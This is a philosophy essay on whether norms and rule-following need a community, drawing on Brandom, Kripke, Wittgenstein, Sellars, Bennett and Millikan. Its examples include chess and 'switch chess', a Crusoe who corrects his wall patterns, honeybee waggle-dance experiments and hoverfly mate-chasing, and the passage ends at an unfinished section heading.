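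Hattiangadi argues that this account fails by Brandom's own standards. She imagines two members of the community without concepts, John and Emma. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red". This disposes Emma to punish him in some circumstances and not in others, and later she does. He might have broken a commitment to say "that's not blue", or one to say "that's not grue". "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Emma cannot have one commitment rather than the other in mind, because she doesn't yet have concepts. If her attitude is only a disposition to hit John, it fits both commitments, for the same reasons that the onlookers' beatings fit both chess and switch chess.

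Brandom could credit Emma with a richer ability. If she can think about what John has committed himself to, her thought picks out one commitment, but she is then applying a concept, which she can do correctly or incorrectly, so the regress of rules returns. If she instead simply perceives that John has done wrong, what he did must already be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we create norms. Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom's account either is a sophisticated dispositional theory or leads to the regress.

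Her first alternative still applies to a larger community. Kripke's point that one person's dispositions are finite holds for a hundred onlookers too, so another version of switch chess could differ from chess only in positions that none of them will ever reach. The onlookers may also all be disposed to make the same mistake, such as hitting people for capturing *en passant*. A community has the advantage that other people can correct an individual's slips, but their agreement doesn't show which rule they agree on.

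A related worry is whether attitudes could create norms at all. Hattiangadi reports an objection by Gideon Rosen, who found no sensible way to understand how taking something to be correct could come before its being correct and make it so. She grants that something similar happens with money, which is money because people treat it as money. But people who use money already have thoughts about it, and Brandom cannot assume such thoughts because he wants to explain how there can be thoughts with content at all.

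Trafford (2017), in *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*, makes the charge of circularity more directly. Norms of reasoning are supposed to come from people's interactions, but those interactions can produce norms only if they are already subject to norms. Trafford also thinks the account gives a settled community too much authority, so that someone who rejects its inferences may seem not to have grasped its concepts. This second criticism is not entirely fair, since Brandom argues later in his book that a whole community can be wrong. Trafford proposes instead that norms are regularities people produce by continually adjusting to one another, mostly without noticing, as they do with pronunciation and gesture in conversation. This plausibly explains how habits spread and settle, but it makes norms regularities again. Two chess players who had adjusted to each other perfectly for 40 moves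 would still have a record that fitted switch chess.

### Brandom's replies

Brandom's main reply is that his critics ask for something he never offered. He distinguishes understanding assessment as sanctioning from understanding sanctioning "in nonnormative terms such as reinforcement". If Emma's response to John is an assessment from the start, we don't have to work out its content from a list of blows.

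Salis defends Brandom along these lines, relying on a reconstruction by Joseph Heath. Heath (2001), in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, calls the first chapter of Brandom's book one of its most unsatisfactory sections. But he distinguishes external sanctions, such as a beating, which only condition behaviour, from internal ones, which change what a person is committed or entitled to. He describes two people who each make moves, form expectations about the other's reply and respond according to whether it meets them. In such an exchange, even a blow with a stick can be a move. Salis argues that Hattiangadi's question about John arises only for someone outside the practice, because participants already know what the punishment was for.

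This is true of chess clubs, where a player whose opponent says "you can't do that" rarely wonders whether the opponent has switch chess in mind. But Emma and John were supposed to show how a practice could have norms before anyone in it had concepts, and it is unclear what they could know about the punishment. According to Salis, Heath finds in Brandom's account a background commitment that participants already implicitly grasp what it is to obey a rule. This commitment makes the account coherent, but accepting it means conceding most of what Hattiangadi wanted. Heath also raises a difficulty about learning. Parents who won't pass a child something until the child asks nicely seem to be using an external sanction, so children may have to enter the practice through the kind of conditioning that was supposed to be insufficient.

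Another reply, from Brandom, is that to find norms in a community, we have to interpret its members as treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. On that interpretation, the members' activity, not ours, gives their performances content. Hattiangadi answers that this doesn't work for creatures whose practice is meant to come before all explicit talk of norms, though it would make sense for an anthropologist who has to apply some standards of her own to understand a distant people. If our attributions have to settle whether Emma is enforcing "not blue" or "not grue", then explicit norms come first after all. Responding to his critics in 1997, Brandom confirmed that he wanted implicit norms to come first, and that creatures without language could treat performances as incorrect by beating one another.

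He could instead give up the demand for a unique norm. A blog post, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), suggests that dispositions rule out many of the norms that fit past behaviour, and sanctions rule out more, so a practice might have norms that are definite enough without being completely definite. The post connects this with Brandom's later book *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), where he compares using concepts to judging cases. A judge has to apply the law that earlier judges applied, but by applying it also helps to settle what it is. This fits the *en passant* case rather well. If the tribe had never faced that position, perhaps nothing yet made the capture right or wrong, and their first argument about it would begin to settle it. It fits switch chess less well, because we want to say that the bishop's move to f5 was already a mistake at move 41, before anyone argued about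 it.

Hattiangadi also considers whether Brandom might refuse to explain norms and start from practices that already have them. She thinks this project is possible, and that most of the book carries it out, but that it doesn't solve the problem he set himself. She concludes that philosophers should reconsider dispositional theories, since Brandom relies on dispositions anyway.

### A board with nobody to object

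Suppose two mechanical arms replace the tribespeople. They make the same 40 moves, and at move 41 one arm puts the bishop on f5. Nobody is watching, and the other arm makes its next move. On Brandom's view, the first arm has not made a mistake by any standard that belongs to the arms, because neither arm treats anything as correct or incorrect. If we later call the move illegal, we are applying our own standard. Adding a buzzer that sounds whenever a bishop leaves its diagonal wouldn't change this, because it would only be another regularity. If the buzzer didn't sound at move 41, it might be broken or it might have been built for switch chess, and we couldn't work out which from its past behaviour.

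The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi draws a similar line with a human example, discussed in *From Observable Regularities to Rule-Governed Practices* (Just, 2024). Someone always avoids stepping on the lines between paving stones, and one day steps on one. Jaeggi says she has done something different but nothing wrong, unless she had made it a rule to avoid the lines. Just accepts that only someone with a rule can violate it, but denies that every requirement on behaviour has to be a rule. Chess makes it seem natural that every requirement is a rule, because its own rules are explicit and allow no excuses. A player who moves a rook diagonally because he mistook it for a bishop has still moved it incorrectly. But leaving a shop without saying goodbye may be rude or acceptable depending on the circumstances, and no unstated rule has to settle which. Just adds that people also recognise some non-human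 behaviour as normative, although explicit rules don't guide it.

Brandom agrees that norms need not be explicit rules, so Just's criticism of Jaeggi doesn't refute him. But it does make it harder to infer that there are no standards from the absence of either rules or assessors. Brandom argues in his first chapter that explicit rules cannot be the source of all norms and that bare regularities cannot be the source of any. This makes assessment the source only if nothing else could be, which the gerrymandering argument doesn't show. An ant's trail following, unlike the arms' chess, has a history of natural selection, which is neither a rule book nor merely a record of what ants do. Whether such a history can pick out one standard among the many that fit the ant's behaviour is a further question, and Brandom's argument is a good test of any answer.

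Brandom's own answer also has trouble with that test. He can say which game the onlookers are enforcing only by starting with assessments that already have definite content. If he may start there, someone who thinks animals have goals could ask to start with goals that already have definite content. He can reply that we know assessment as participants, because we correct one another every day, whereas nobody takes part in the life of an ant. This is a good reason to start with people when explaining norms, but it doesn't show that norms originated with people.

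## A person alone on an island

On Brandom's account, norms need people who hold one another to things. Perhaps one person could do this alone, by holding herself to a standard. *Philosophical Investigations* prompted a long argument about this, and *Solitary rule-following* (1992) found philosophers as sharply divided as they had been thirty years before. The usual example is Robinson Crusoe, but philosophers have had different Crusoes in mind:

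- Defoe's Crusoe grew up in England and brought English and arithmetic to the island with him.
- A lifelong solitary has never had any contact with other people.
- A person considered in isolation may live anywhere, even in London. The phrase comes from Kripke, and it means that we look only at facts about her and leave every community out of the picture.

Nearly everyone agrees that Defoe's Crusoe can follow rules. Malcolm (1989) points out in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* that people work out their income tax alone, and that a shipwreck would not make them forget how to count. Kusch disagrees, arguing in *Normativity and Community* that someone can follow a rule only while she belongs to a group whose other members follow the same rule. Suppose someone makes it his own rule to go running in the morning. If he alone decides whether a hangover excuses him, whatever he decides is right,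 and the rule doesn't constrain him. This is true of many resolutions, but it is less convincing for a Crusoe who miscounts his barrels. Colin McGinn asked whether a sleeper could still follow rules when she woke if everyone else had died overnight. Kusch replies that this only restates the disagreement, but most people would probably agree with McGinn that she could.

Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, wonders whether Crusoe's use of words might drift over the years without his noticing. It can drift only if there is something for it to drift from. For Defoe's Crusoe, this could be English. Someone who has always been alone is a harder case, because he has only his own earlier use.

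### Winch's dog

Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that a person can follow a rule only if it is possible to make a mistake in following it. A mistake goes against an established standard, so it must be recognisable as a mistake. Winch adds that an established standard requires an "external check", which only contact with other individuals makes possible (quoted in Sirichan, *Regularities and Social Practices*, 2024).

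Winch's requirement of actual contact with other people is much stronger than the requirement that someone else could recognise a mistake. A castaway who scratches a wrong sum on a cliff meets the weaker requirement, because a visitor who worked out the numerals could recognise the mistake, even if no visitor ever comes. To get from the weaker requirement to the stronger, Winch has to assume that nobody can check their own work.

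Winch contrasted a person who learns to continue a series of numbers with a dog that learns to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its trainer gives the word. He thought the dog had only acquired a conditioned response, whereas the person knows the right way to go on, even if she can't state the rule. But the dog is an awkward example for him because it has an external check on its behaviour. Its trainer can see when it eats the sugar too soon, and can scold it. If the dog still isn't following a rule, then following a rule must take more than an external check.

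Winch would say that the dog trained to do a trick with sugar lacks understanding. *Winch on Following a Rule* suggests that he underrates conditioning. It quotes Michael Polanyi's remark that Pavlov's dog learns to expect an event from a sign, and does not snap at the bell as if it were food. An animal that expects food can be wrong, because the food may not come. But this is a mistake about what will happen, and it doesn't show that the dog with the sugar understands that it has done the trick badly.

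### Can one person carry on a trade?

Malcolm defends the community view and attributes it to Wittgenstein. He doesn't think people consult one another before they follow a rule. Drivers in London don't vote on which way a sign-post points, but if they constantly disagreed about it, it would stop functioning as a sign-post. In a similar example from his lectures, Wittgenstein imagines people multiplying numbers with a thousand digits and getting different results, which checking doesn't reconcile. He would say that this has "ceased to be a calculation".

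Wittgenstein also imagined a chimpanzee that scratches a figure in the earth, and another that then scratches a row of the same figures. Whatever goes on in their minds, the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one. He wrote that we would say one writes down rules and the other follows them if there were also demonstration and imitation, failed attempts, rewards and punishments, and if the trained chimpanzee finally made rows of figures it had never seen. By contrast, a caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall for amusement doesn't follow a rule just because we can write a formula for the pattern.

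Malcolm argues that a word can be used correctly or incorrectly only if its meaning is independent of what any one speaker does with it. He thinks the marks and sounds of someone who has always lived alone have no such independent meaning, because there is only that person's own use of them. Wittgenstein asked whether "Could a solitary person follow a rule?" is like "Can a solitary person carry on a trade?", and left the question open. Malcolm thinks they are alike, and that someone who has always lived alone could no more have a language than buy and sell.

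The quotations are good evidence that Wittgenstein thought rules depend on agreement, but weaker evidence that he was right. The dispute is about whether a rule needs other followers by definition, as a trade needs customers. Our concept of a rule may not settle this. Leslie Stevenson has pointed out that nobody has ever met an articulate person who grew up alone, so we have never had to decide what to say about one.

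### Four dots on a wall

Malcolm was criticising Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who had argued that a practice must be "sharable" but need not be shared. They replied in *Malcolm on Language and Rules* (Baker and Hacker, 1990) that agreement is necessary for a shared language but not for language as such.

Their most detailed example dates from 1984, and *Normativity and Community* quotes it. Crusoe decorates the walls of his house with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots. When he notices four dots in a row, he is annoyed with himself, goes back and rubs one out. He may also compare the marks nearby with his "master-pattern". They conclude that his behaviour, including his corrections, shows both that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it.

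One might summarise this as the view that regular behaviour becomes rule-following when it is complex enough. But the weather is complex too, and the passages that Malcolm and Kusch quote ask for more specific things:

- Repetition. The activity takes place on many occasions.
- A standard. Crusoe uses the formulation of the rule "as a canon or norm of correctness".
- Correction towards the standard. He changes the marks to fit the master-pattern, and doesn't change the master-pattern to fit the marks.
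- Mistakes that he may miss. He notices his errors "occasionally (but maybe not always)", so a wall can look right to him and be wrong.
- Teachability. Someone else could learn the technique and judge whether a stretch of wall is correct.

Crusoe must do enough that another person could understand and explain what he is doing, but he doesn't have to explain the pattern to anyone himself.

Meredith Williams objected that we couldn't tell the islander's corrections from a change of rule. The fourth dot might have been a permitted exception, and what looked like annoyance might have been rebellion against the old pattern. One incident does leave this open. But if he removed extra dots from every wall for years, and walked back to the master-pattern whenever he lost his place, it would be perverse to call this rebellion. Kripke's sceptic could still find a strange rule that fits everything the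 islander has done, but the onlookers at the chessboard faced the same problem.

A creature without language could satisfy much of the list. The master-pattern is a row of marks, so Crusoe needs no words to use it. Wittgenstein doubted that a thrush gives itself a rule when it repeats a phrase, but young birds of many species memorise an adult's song and practise until their own singing resembles it. They have repetition, a standard separate from the performance, and correction towards it, and a biologist can say which notes are still wrong. It is less clear that the bird uses the remembered song *as* a standard, because its brain might only reduce a mismatch, as a thermostat does. Crusoe could show that he uses his pattern as a standard by consulting it when he is unsure, and by ignoring it without annoyance when he only wants to doodle. Neither seems to require language, though it would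 be much easier to know what he was doing if we could ask him.

Baker and Hacker may not have wanted to go so far. They write of a "formulation" of the rule, and say elsewhere that a solitary man has mastered a language if his symbols resemble familiar languages "closely enough". Wittgenstein's trained chimpanzees have company but no language. So the idea of a rich setting can combine two demands, one for other individuals and one for something like symbols, and each needs its own argument.

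Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, argues that following rules requires other individuals because people who follow rules continually adjust their behaviour to one another. Languages keep changing, and speakers have to change with them. This is a good reason to think that a living language needs a community, but it doesn't apply to Crusoe's pattern of dots, which doesn't have to change.

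### Taking Crusoe into our community

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, grants the sceptic that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when we may *say* that she does. Under the test quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answers must agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases, and her wrong answers must usually look like mistakes in carrying out the same procedure. The test is useful because we can use it to decide, for instance, which grocers to rely on to count out five apples.

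A person considered in isolation has nobody else's agreement to appeal to. Weir explains in *Wittgenstein on Rule Following* that such a person would have only their own confidence to go by, like Wittgenstein's diarist. But for Kripke, physical isolation doesn't rule out following rules. He wrote that when we credit Crusoe with following rules, we are "taking him into our community" and judging him by our own criteria. So even someone who has always lived alone may count as following rules, if he passes the tests we apply to one another.

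This does place the practice with the observer, since we test people and attribute rules to them, and the islander takes no part in that. Kripke accepts that there is no fact about the islander for us to measure, as there is about the height of a mountain. He accepts the same about Londoners, so the islander is no worse off in this respect. It is still odd that the islander's mistakes should depend on tests he never takes. Kripke might reply that he has told us when we may call something a mistake, and that there is no answer to the further question of what makes it one.

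His critics disagree about what the tests should be. Baker and Hacker ask why Crusoe's rules must be ours. They argue that he could invent new games, and that we would then have to find out what counts as correct in *his* practice. Kusch, by contrast, objects that our main test is whether people can explain themselves, which we can't find out without talking to them.

Whether we can admit the ant by the same move also depends on the tests. Kripke allows us to say that "any individual" who passes them follows a rule. If passing means mostly doing what we would do when told to follow a line, an ant on a scent trail passes, and so does a toy car that steers along a painted stripe. If it means checking against a standard and correcting towards it, the trail experiments give no reason to think that the ant passes. It would then fail because of something about the ant itself. We therefore have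 to work out what a rich setting must contain before we know which creatures to take into our community.

### Yesterday's self

Blackburn objects that Kripke never describes what it is for a rule to be in force in a way that explains why a community could have one but a single person could not. He argues that the members of a community are related to one another as a person's momentary stages are. If a community can congratulate itself on agreeing, an individual can congratulate himself on agreeing with his earlier selves.

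Kusch answers, following Michael Esfeld, that earlier selves can't reply. His family can browbeat him or surprise him with an argument, but yesterday's self can't, so today's self always has the last word. This is a real difference, but earlier selves can leave records. If a castaway cuts a notch each morning and also keeps a pebble for each day, he may find that the two counts disagree, and he can't make them agree just by deciding that they do.

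In an example from Grant Gillett, a boy alone on an island keeps dried fruit in pots he has dyed red. His colour vision changes, and he thinks he has used up his fruit, but later finds that he hasn't. Kusch replies that surprise or disappointment wouldn't give the boy a concept of correctness, and that if he could work out that his eyes were at fault, he must already have had the concept. Kusch seems right, but the boy was wrong about the fruit whether or not he had the concept, and his mistake didn't depend on anyone else.

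Communities face a version of the same difficulty. John McDowell pointed out that if only a community's approval counts, whatever seems right to the whole community will be right. Donna Summerfield replied that individual members can still be wrong by the standard of the others, but that doesn't help with a mistake they all share, like the onlookers' mistake about *en passant*. Sirichan makes a similar complaint against Winch, and recalls Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Other people are a better check than old notches because they can argue, but they don't seem to be the only possible check.

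### How company might have produced rules

Even if a lone person could follow rules, the ability may have arisen through dealings with other people. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, imagines "humanoids", who are like us except that they don't yet follow rules. Conditioning makes them sensitive to a class of things, say ripe fruit, as it does with simple animals. Because they also act together for goals none could reach alone, they become aware of the class as something to track in common. Finally, they teach and learn from one another. When two of them sort a fruit differently, they can recognise that at least one of them is not working properly.

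According to Pettit, a rule-follower must consciously and intentionally try to conform to the rule, and must be able to fail. She can act from habit most of the time, as long as she is ready to intervene. Pettit compares this to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle and acts only when one strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato will notice when she bites into it, and will then look more carefully. Someone who has always lived alone could notice that too. Pettit argues that joint action and teaching would make rule-following very likely to emerge, but this doesn't show that they are necessary for it.

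The hardest step is from disagreement to error. Two humanoids who sort a fruit differently might just be tracking different classes. If they store food together, they have a reason to think otherwise, because the food will spoil if one keeps putting in what the other takes out. But Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may already presuppose rule-following, and Pettit presents the 2023 version partly as a reply. Joint action illustrates the worry, because creatures that act together for a goal can already succeed or fail at it. If they can have such goals before they follow rules, the story isn't circular, but then their goals have correctness conditions before they have any practice of correcting one another.

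## A honeybee's dance

Unlike Crusoe, a honeybee lives among thousands of others. A forager that has found good food often recruits nestmates by dancing on the comb inside the dark hive. It runs forward while waggling its abdomen, then circles back to repeat the run, alternating between left and right so that its path forms a figure of eight. Other bees follow it, touching its abdomen with their antennae, and then fly out to look for the food.

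The angle of the waggle run corresponds to the direction of the food. On the vertical comb, straight up stands for the sun's compass direction, so a run 20 degrees to the right of vertical sends followers 20 degrees to the right of the sun. The run lasts longer when the food is further away, and the bee judges the distance by how much scenery has moved past its eyes in flight. We can therefore compare a dance with the place the dancer has come from, and biologists routinely speak of errors in dances.

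### Between conforming and obeying

Wilfrid Sellars, on whose work Brandom draws, discussed the dance in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) because of a problem about how children learn language. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, a child has to understand those rules. But understanding a rule about words seems to require a language, whose rules she must already have learned. If the child instead merely conforms to the rules, it looks like an accident that her words fit together.

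Sellars thought this was a false choice. A bee's wiggle can occur *because* of its place in the dance, although no bee envisages the dance or intends to perform it. This sounds mysterious, since an abstract pattern can't move a bee's abdomen. Sellars removed the mystery with an evolutionary explanation in three steps:

1. Some bees happen to move in the pattern. Their movements do not yet occur because of it.
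2. Having a "wiring diagram" that produces the pattern helps groups of bees to survive.
3. Through heredity and natural selection, all bees come to have this wiring.

So the pattern affects today's bees only through dances that earlier bees performed. The first bee to dance and a modern bee might make exactly the same movements, but only the modern bee's wiggles would occur because of the dance. Pattern-governed behaviour is more than a regularity because it has this kind of cause.

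Sellars saw a parallel between learning and evolution. We can think of one animal as a series of short-lived animals, each of which inherits its habits from the one before. New habits then correspond to mutations, and reward corresponds to natural selection. In this way a child can come to speak as she does because of the whole system of moves in the game of her language, without having the system in mind. Obeying the rules of that game also involves a second game, in which people state those rules.

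This gives a clear sense to the weaker reading of "because of", on which a creature behaves as it does because that pattern of behaviour had good results in the past. But the three steps only explain why bees dance as they do. They include no claim about how bees ought to dance. Sellars later wrote more about where such a claim might enter the account.

### Clocks, parents and beekeepers

Sellars came to distinguish rules about what someone ought to do from rules about what ought to be. "If you have made a promise, keep it" is a rule of the first kind, which a person can act on. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" is a rule of the second kind. A clock can't act on it, but one that strikes at twenty past still fails to meet it. Rules of the second kind apply to people too. Someone ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although she can't simply decide to feel it.

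Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, applied this to children. When a child sees something red and says "This is red", she usually hasn't decided to say so, just as one can't decide to believe there is a burglar in the next room. Her parents think children ought to respond to red things in this way, and conclude that they ought to encourage her when she does and correct her when she doesn't. She conforms to a rule about what ought to be because her parents obey rules about what to do. Later she grasps the rules herself, and can criticise other people's speech and her own.

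A bee has no such trainer. It also doesn't seem to be subject to rules about what to do, since nothing suggests that it grasps any. It is harder to say whether rules about what ought to be the case apply to it. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, suggests that this depends on whether the behaviour was selected. Natural selection shaped the bee's dance much as a clockmaker shapes a clock's chimes, but nothing selected the steady acceleration of a falling stone, so the stone isn't subject even to this weaker kind of rule.

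But the clockmaker both selects the chimes and thinks that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, whereas natural selection only selects. It has also given some bacteria resistance to antibiotics, yet few people would say that a bacterium *ought* to survive the drug. In the child's case, too, Sellars thinks the rule helps explain her speech only because her trainers had it in mind. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) likewise describes these rules as ones that a society reinforces.

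A beekeeper who wants honey could supply the missing thought that the dances ought to be accurate. The dances would then fall under a rule as a clock's chimes do. But a neighbour who wanted the bees kept off his clover could equally think that they ought to dance badly, and neither opinion explains why bees dance. So the bee probably isn't subject to either kind of Sellarsian "ought". Its dance may still have a condition that it can meet or fail to meet, and selection might explain why that condition matters, as defenders of biological functions believe.

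### Improving the bees

Jonathan Bennett asked in *Rationality* (1964) what bees would have to do before rules governed their dance. Bennett (1986) recalled in *Preface of second edition of Rationality* that the book began when he couldn't say why an amoeba's moving away from a drop of acid doesn't count as a statement that the acid is there, or at least as evidence that the amoeba believes it. He decided to start with behaviour that clearly isn't rational and add to it step by step. If we start from human talk, we may mistake something that matters to us only socially for something essential.

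According to Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Bennett allowed that rules "cover" the dances of real bees, since we can state rules that the dances fit. But he denied that the bees *have* rules, because a creature that has a rule must be able to break it. For that, he thought, bees would need what he called denial behaviour, a distinctive way of behaving that they show whenever they have just seen another bee break the rules, in a dance or on the flight after it, and know that it has done so, but never otherwise. An imaginary example is a bee that flies where a dance directed it, finds a bare field, and returns to buzz at the dancer in a way it never does otherwise.

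Using the word "knows" may seem to assume what Bennett wanted to explain. But he held that whether an animal's behaviour justifies crediting it with a concept depends partly on whether *we* need the concept to describe the situations in which the behaviour occurs. He still liked this idea in 1986, and it helps here. We can describe when bees dance by mentioning sugar and the sun. But suppose they buzzed at dances that were too long, dances at the wrong angle and followers that flew the wrong way, and that these had nothing in common except being mistakes. Then we would need the concept of a mistake to describe when they buzzed. This is a better test than asking whether we know how bees could acquire the concept, as Kusch did with ants.

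A real honeybee that has met danger at a feeding place may butt a nestmate whose dance advertises that place and give a brief vibration, which tends to stop the dance. This looks a little like denial, though the dance may be accurate. Danger at the food sets off the signal, so we can describe when it occurs without mentioning mistakes.

After denial, Bennett went on to imagine bees with dances about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food. The parts of these dances could combine in new ways. He also saw that other bees would need to be able to challenge a denial, since otherwise one bee could deprive the colony of all its reasons by denying everything. To object to a bad reason, a bee would have to understand that the same kind of reason is bad on other occasions too. Bennett concluded that beliefs about the past and general beliefs require language, and that having such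 beliefs is what sets people apart from other animals. He retracted the arguments in 1976, but ten years later he thought he had retracted them too hastily.

Dennett objects that Bennett missed an intermediate possibility, in which a creature does something for a reason without having the reason. When a predator chases them, some gazelles leap high into the air because this shows that they are fit and hard to catch, but neither the gazelle nor the predator needs to understand this. Bees dance for a reason in the same sense. Dennett adds that Bennett's demand for reasons would also disqualify young children, who say thousands of things before they show clear evidence of having reasons for them.

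Dennett is right that there is a middle ground, and Sellars's child is already on it. But the objection doesn't show that bees have rules. The kind of reason Dennett gives explains why bees dance at all, whereas Bennett asked whether bees ever treat a particular dance as wrong.

### Bees with nobody to follow

When Sellars and Bennett wrote, biologists generally took the dance to be innate, and in Sellars's three steps only heredity passes it on. *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether bees also learn from one another. Workers normally follow other bees' dances before they first dance. The researchers prevented this by setting up five colonies, each with a queen and 2,800 one-day-old workers. No bee danced in these colonies until the first workers were old enough to forage, at about nine days, so those workers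 had no dances to follow. Five control colonies contained workers of all ages, including experienced dancers.

The researchers trained foragers to visit a feeder 150 metres from the hive and filmed the first dances of five bees in each colony. They filmed the same bees again twenty days later, when the bees were near the end of their lives. They analysed six waggle runs from each dance, and the person measuring them didn't know which kind of colony a bee came from.

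| Measure | First dances of bees with nobody to follow | The same bees 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between the angles of the runs | Wider than in control bees | Narrower than before |
| Failure to alternate left and right turns | More frequent than in control bees | Less frequent than before |
| Length of the runs | Longer than in control bees, as if for more distant food | No significant change, so longer than in control bees of the same age |

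The result for the length of runs is the strongest. The statistical model accounted for 79% of the variation in length, but only 12% of the variation in the spread of angles. The untaught bees' angles improved while the control bees' angles showed no significant change, but a direct test didn't establish that the two groups changed by different amounts. The improvement could have come from age, from practice in flying and dancing, or from following other bees. Dong and colleagues think that bees following the untaught dancers could still have obtained a roughly correct direction by averaging several runs.

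Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed bees from the part of the comb where foragers dance. They report in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* that dancers with fewer followers varied more in both the angle and the length of their runs. The untaught bees in the earlier experiment had fewer followers than the control bees, so a small audience may explain some of their imprecision. It doesn't obviously explain why their runs were longer on average, or why their angles improved even though their audiences hadn't grown significantly.

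So bees probably learn part of the dance from other bees. *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) still describes the distance code as largely genetic, with a possible element of cultural transmission. This changes Sellars's third step, since heredity may not pass on the whole pattern. His general idea still holds, because the bee needn't envisage the dance to learn it.

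It is less clear that learning brings the dance closer to a practice. Experienced bees dance to recruit foragers, and there was no sign in the experiment that they instruct beginners. Dancers do get feedback from their followers, probably through touch, but it seems to concern how many bees are following rather than how well the dancer is doing. Lin and colleagues suggest that when followers are scarce, the dancer searches more widely for an audience, which makes its dance less precise. So if bees abandoned a bad dancer, its next dance might well be worse. A young bee that learns by following others is more like someone picking up an accent than a pupil corrected by a teacher.

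But the length of the runs raises a question about standards. Dong and colleagues write that the untaught bees encoded distance "incorrectly", whereas a report in Lab Manager describes them as having developed a new dialect, which would make their dances different rather than wrong. The researchers measured the dances, not where the followers flew, so the experiment doesn't settle which description is better. If an untaught bee danced in an ordinary colony, its followers would presumably fly past the feeder. But if all the bees in its own colony made and read long runs the same way, its followers might arrive at the right place.

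In that case, whether a run is too long depends on how other bees respond to it, as well as on where the food is. The dance resembles a human convention in this respect. The resemblance doesn't depend on social learning, because dancers and followers would have to match even if every bee inherited its code, and it doesn't require any bee to correct another. But calling a run too long assumes that a dance is supposed to get followers to the food, and the obvious place to look for a reason to think so is the history of selection that Sellars described.

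## A hoverfly chasing a mate

Sellars used natural selection to explain why bees dance. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that selection also supplies a standard for behaviour, and that this answers Kripke's sceptic. If the argument works, a creature can get things wrong even if nobody has taught it, corrected it or held it to a standard. The main example is a hoverfly chasing a mate.

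Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, which keeps their flight muscles warm and lets them dart after any female that passes. They have to be quick, and they aren't careful, so they also chase pebbles, midges and distant birds. A male doesn't turn towards the target and track it, as a housefly does. He turns away from it and accelerates in a straight line to intercept it. Biologists who studied these chases outdoors found that the turn fits a formula:

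turn = θ − 0.1 × ω ± 180°

Here θ is how many degrees to one side the male sees the target, and ω is how fast it moves across his view, in degrees per second. Angles and movements to the right are positive, and those to the left are negative. If he sees a target 60 degrees to his right, moving further right at 100 degrees per second, then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees to the left. (Adding 180 instead gives 230 degrees to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.) A turn of 120 degrees to the left would have pointed him directly away from the target. Turning away like this can bring him to a female because one that has only just come into view is flying towards him. He sets off in roughly the direction she is flying, and she catches up with him.

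The formula doesn't include the target's distance or its true speed. According to the biologists, it works because females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres a second. Their similar size means that a male first sees one at about 0.7 metres. A bird comes into view from much further away, so the same turn won't take him to it.

### What the turn is for

A trait's proper function, which Millikan here calls its biological purpose, is what the trait did for an animal's ancestors that helps explain why the trait still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts left descendants. The male's turning mechanism brought his ancestors together with females. It also made them conspicuous to predators, but that doesn't help explain why the mechanism spread.

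This history is supposed to pick out one rule from the many that fit past behaviour. Suppose no female has ever approached a male so that she moved clockwise across his view at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. Then every successful chase in history also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, under which a male turns by the formula except at those speeds, when he does nothing. This rule is like quaddition or switch chess. But the exception doesn't help to explain how any male caught a female, so we can leave it out without weakening the explanation. Similarly, we can explain why a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm by mentioning the fur and not the colour.

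Suppose that the nervous systems of all male hoverflies give them a blind spot at those speeds. The quoverfly rule then describes exactly what every healthy male is disposed to do, so a regularist would have to say that none of them makes a mistake. Millikan says they all fall short whenever such a female passes and they don't chase her, because no male ever became an ancestor by staying put. How often a mechanism succeeds doesn't matter either. Sperm have tails for reaching an ovum, although very few reach one. A male that can't see at all has the same biological purpose as the others. A male that faces the right way only because the wind blew him round hasn't exercised any ability.

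This deals with Kripke's problem of error, because what a mechanism is for can differ from what it does. It also deals with the finitude problem, at least for flies. Even if no male has ever seen a target at exactly 60 degrees moving at exactly 100 degrees a second, a turn of 130 degrees is still right, because it follows from the rule that explains the successes at other angles.

The argument assumes that the quoverfly rule is the hoverfly rule with something added, and Millikan admits that this depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties. David Lewis relied on the same distinction, but it doesn't by itself make departing from the natural rule a mistake. On Millikan's theory, departing from the rule is a mistake because the fly fails to do what brought its ancestors their mates.

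The blind spot is a harder case than the unused exception. The males' ancestors presumably had it too, so the mechanism that selection preserved never turned a fly at those speeds, and a description that includes the blind spot is more accurate about how the mechanism works. But we can leave the blind spot out of the mechanism's function because it never helped a male catch a female. If it had been useful, say by keeping males from darting at fast predators, it would have been part of the function. So we need to know why the blind spot is there, as well as which rule is simpler.

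An animal can also acquire purposes of its own by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating something will later avoid whatever tastes the same, because it has inherited a mechanism that protected its ancestors from poison. If it falls ill after eating soap, avoiding the taste of soap becomes one of its biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Millikan accepts that a rat could learn to avoid corn in this way and starve, while doing exactly what its mechanism requires.

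### Females or small dark things?

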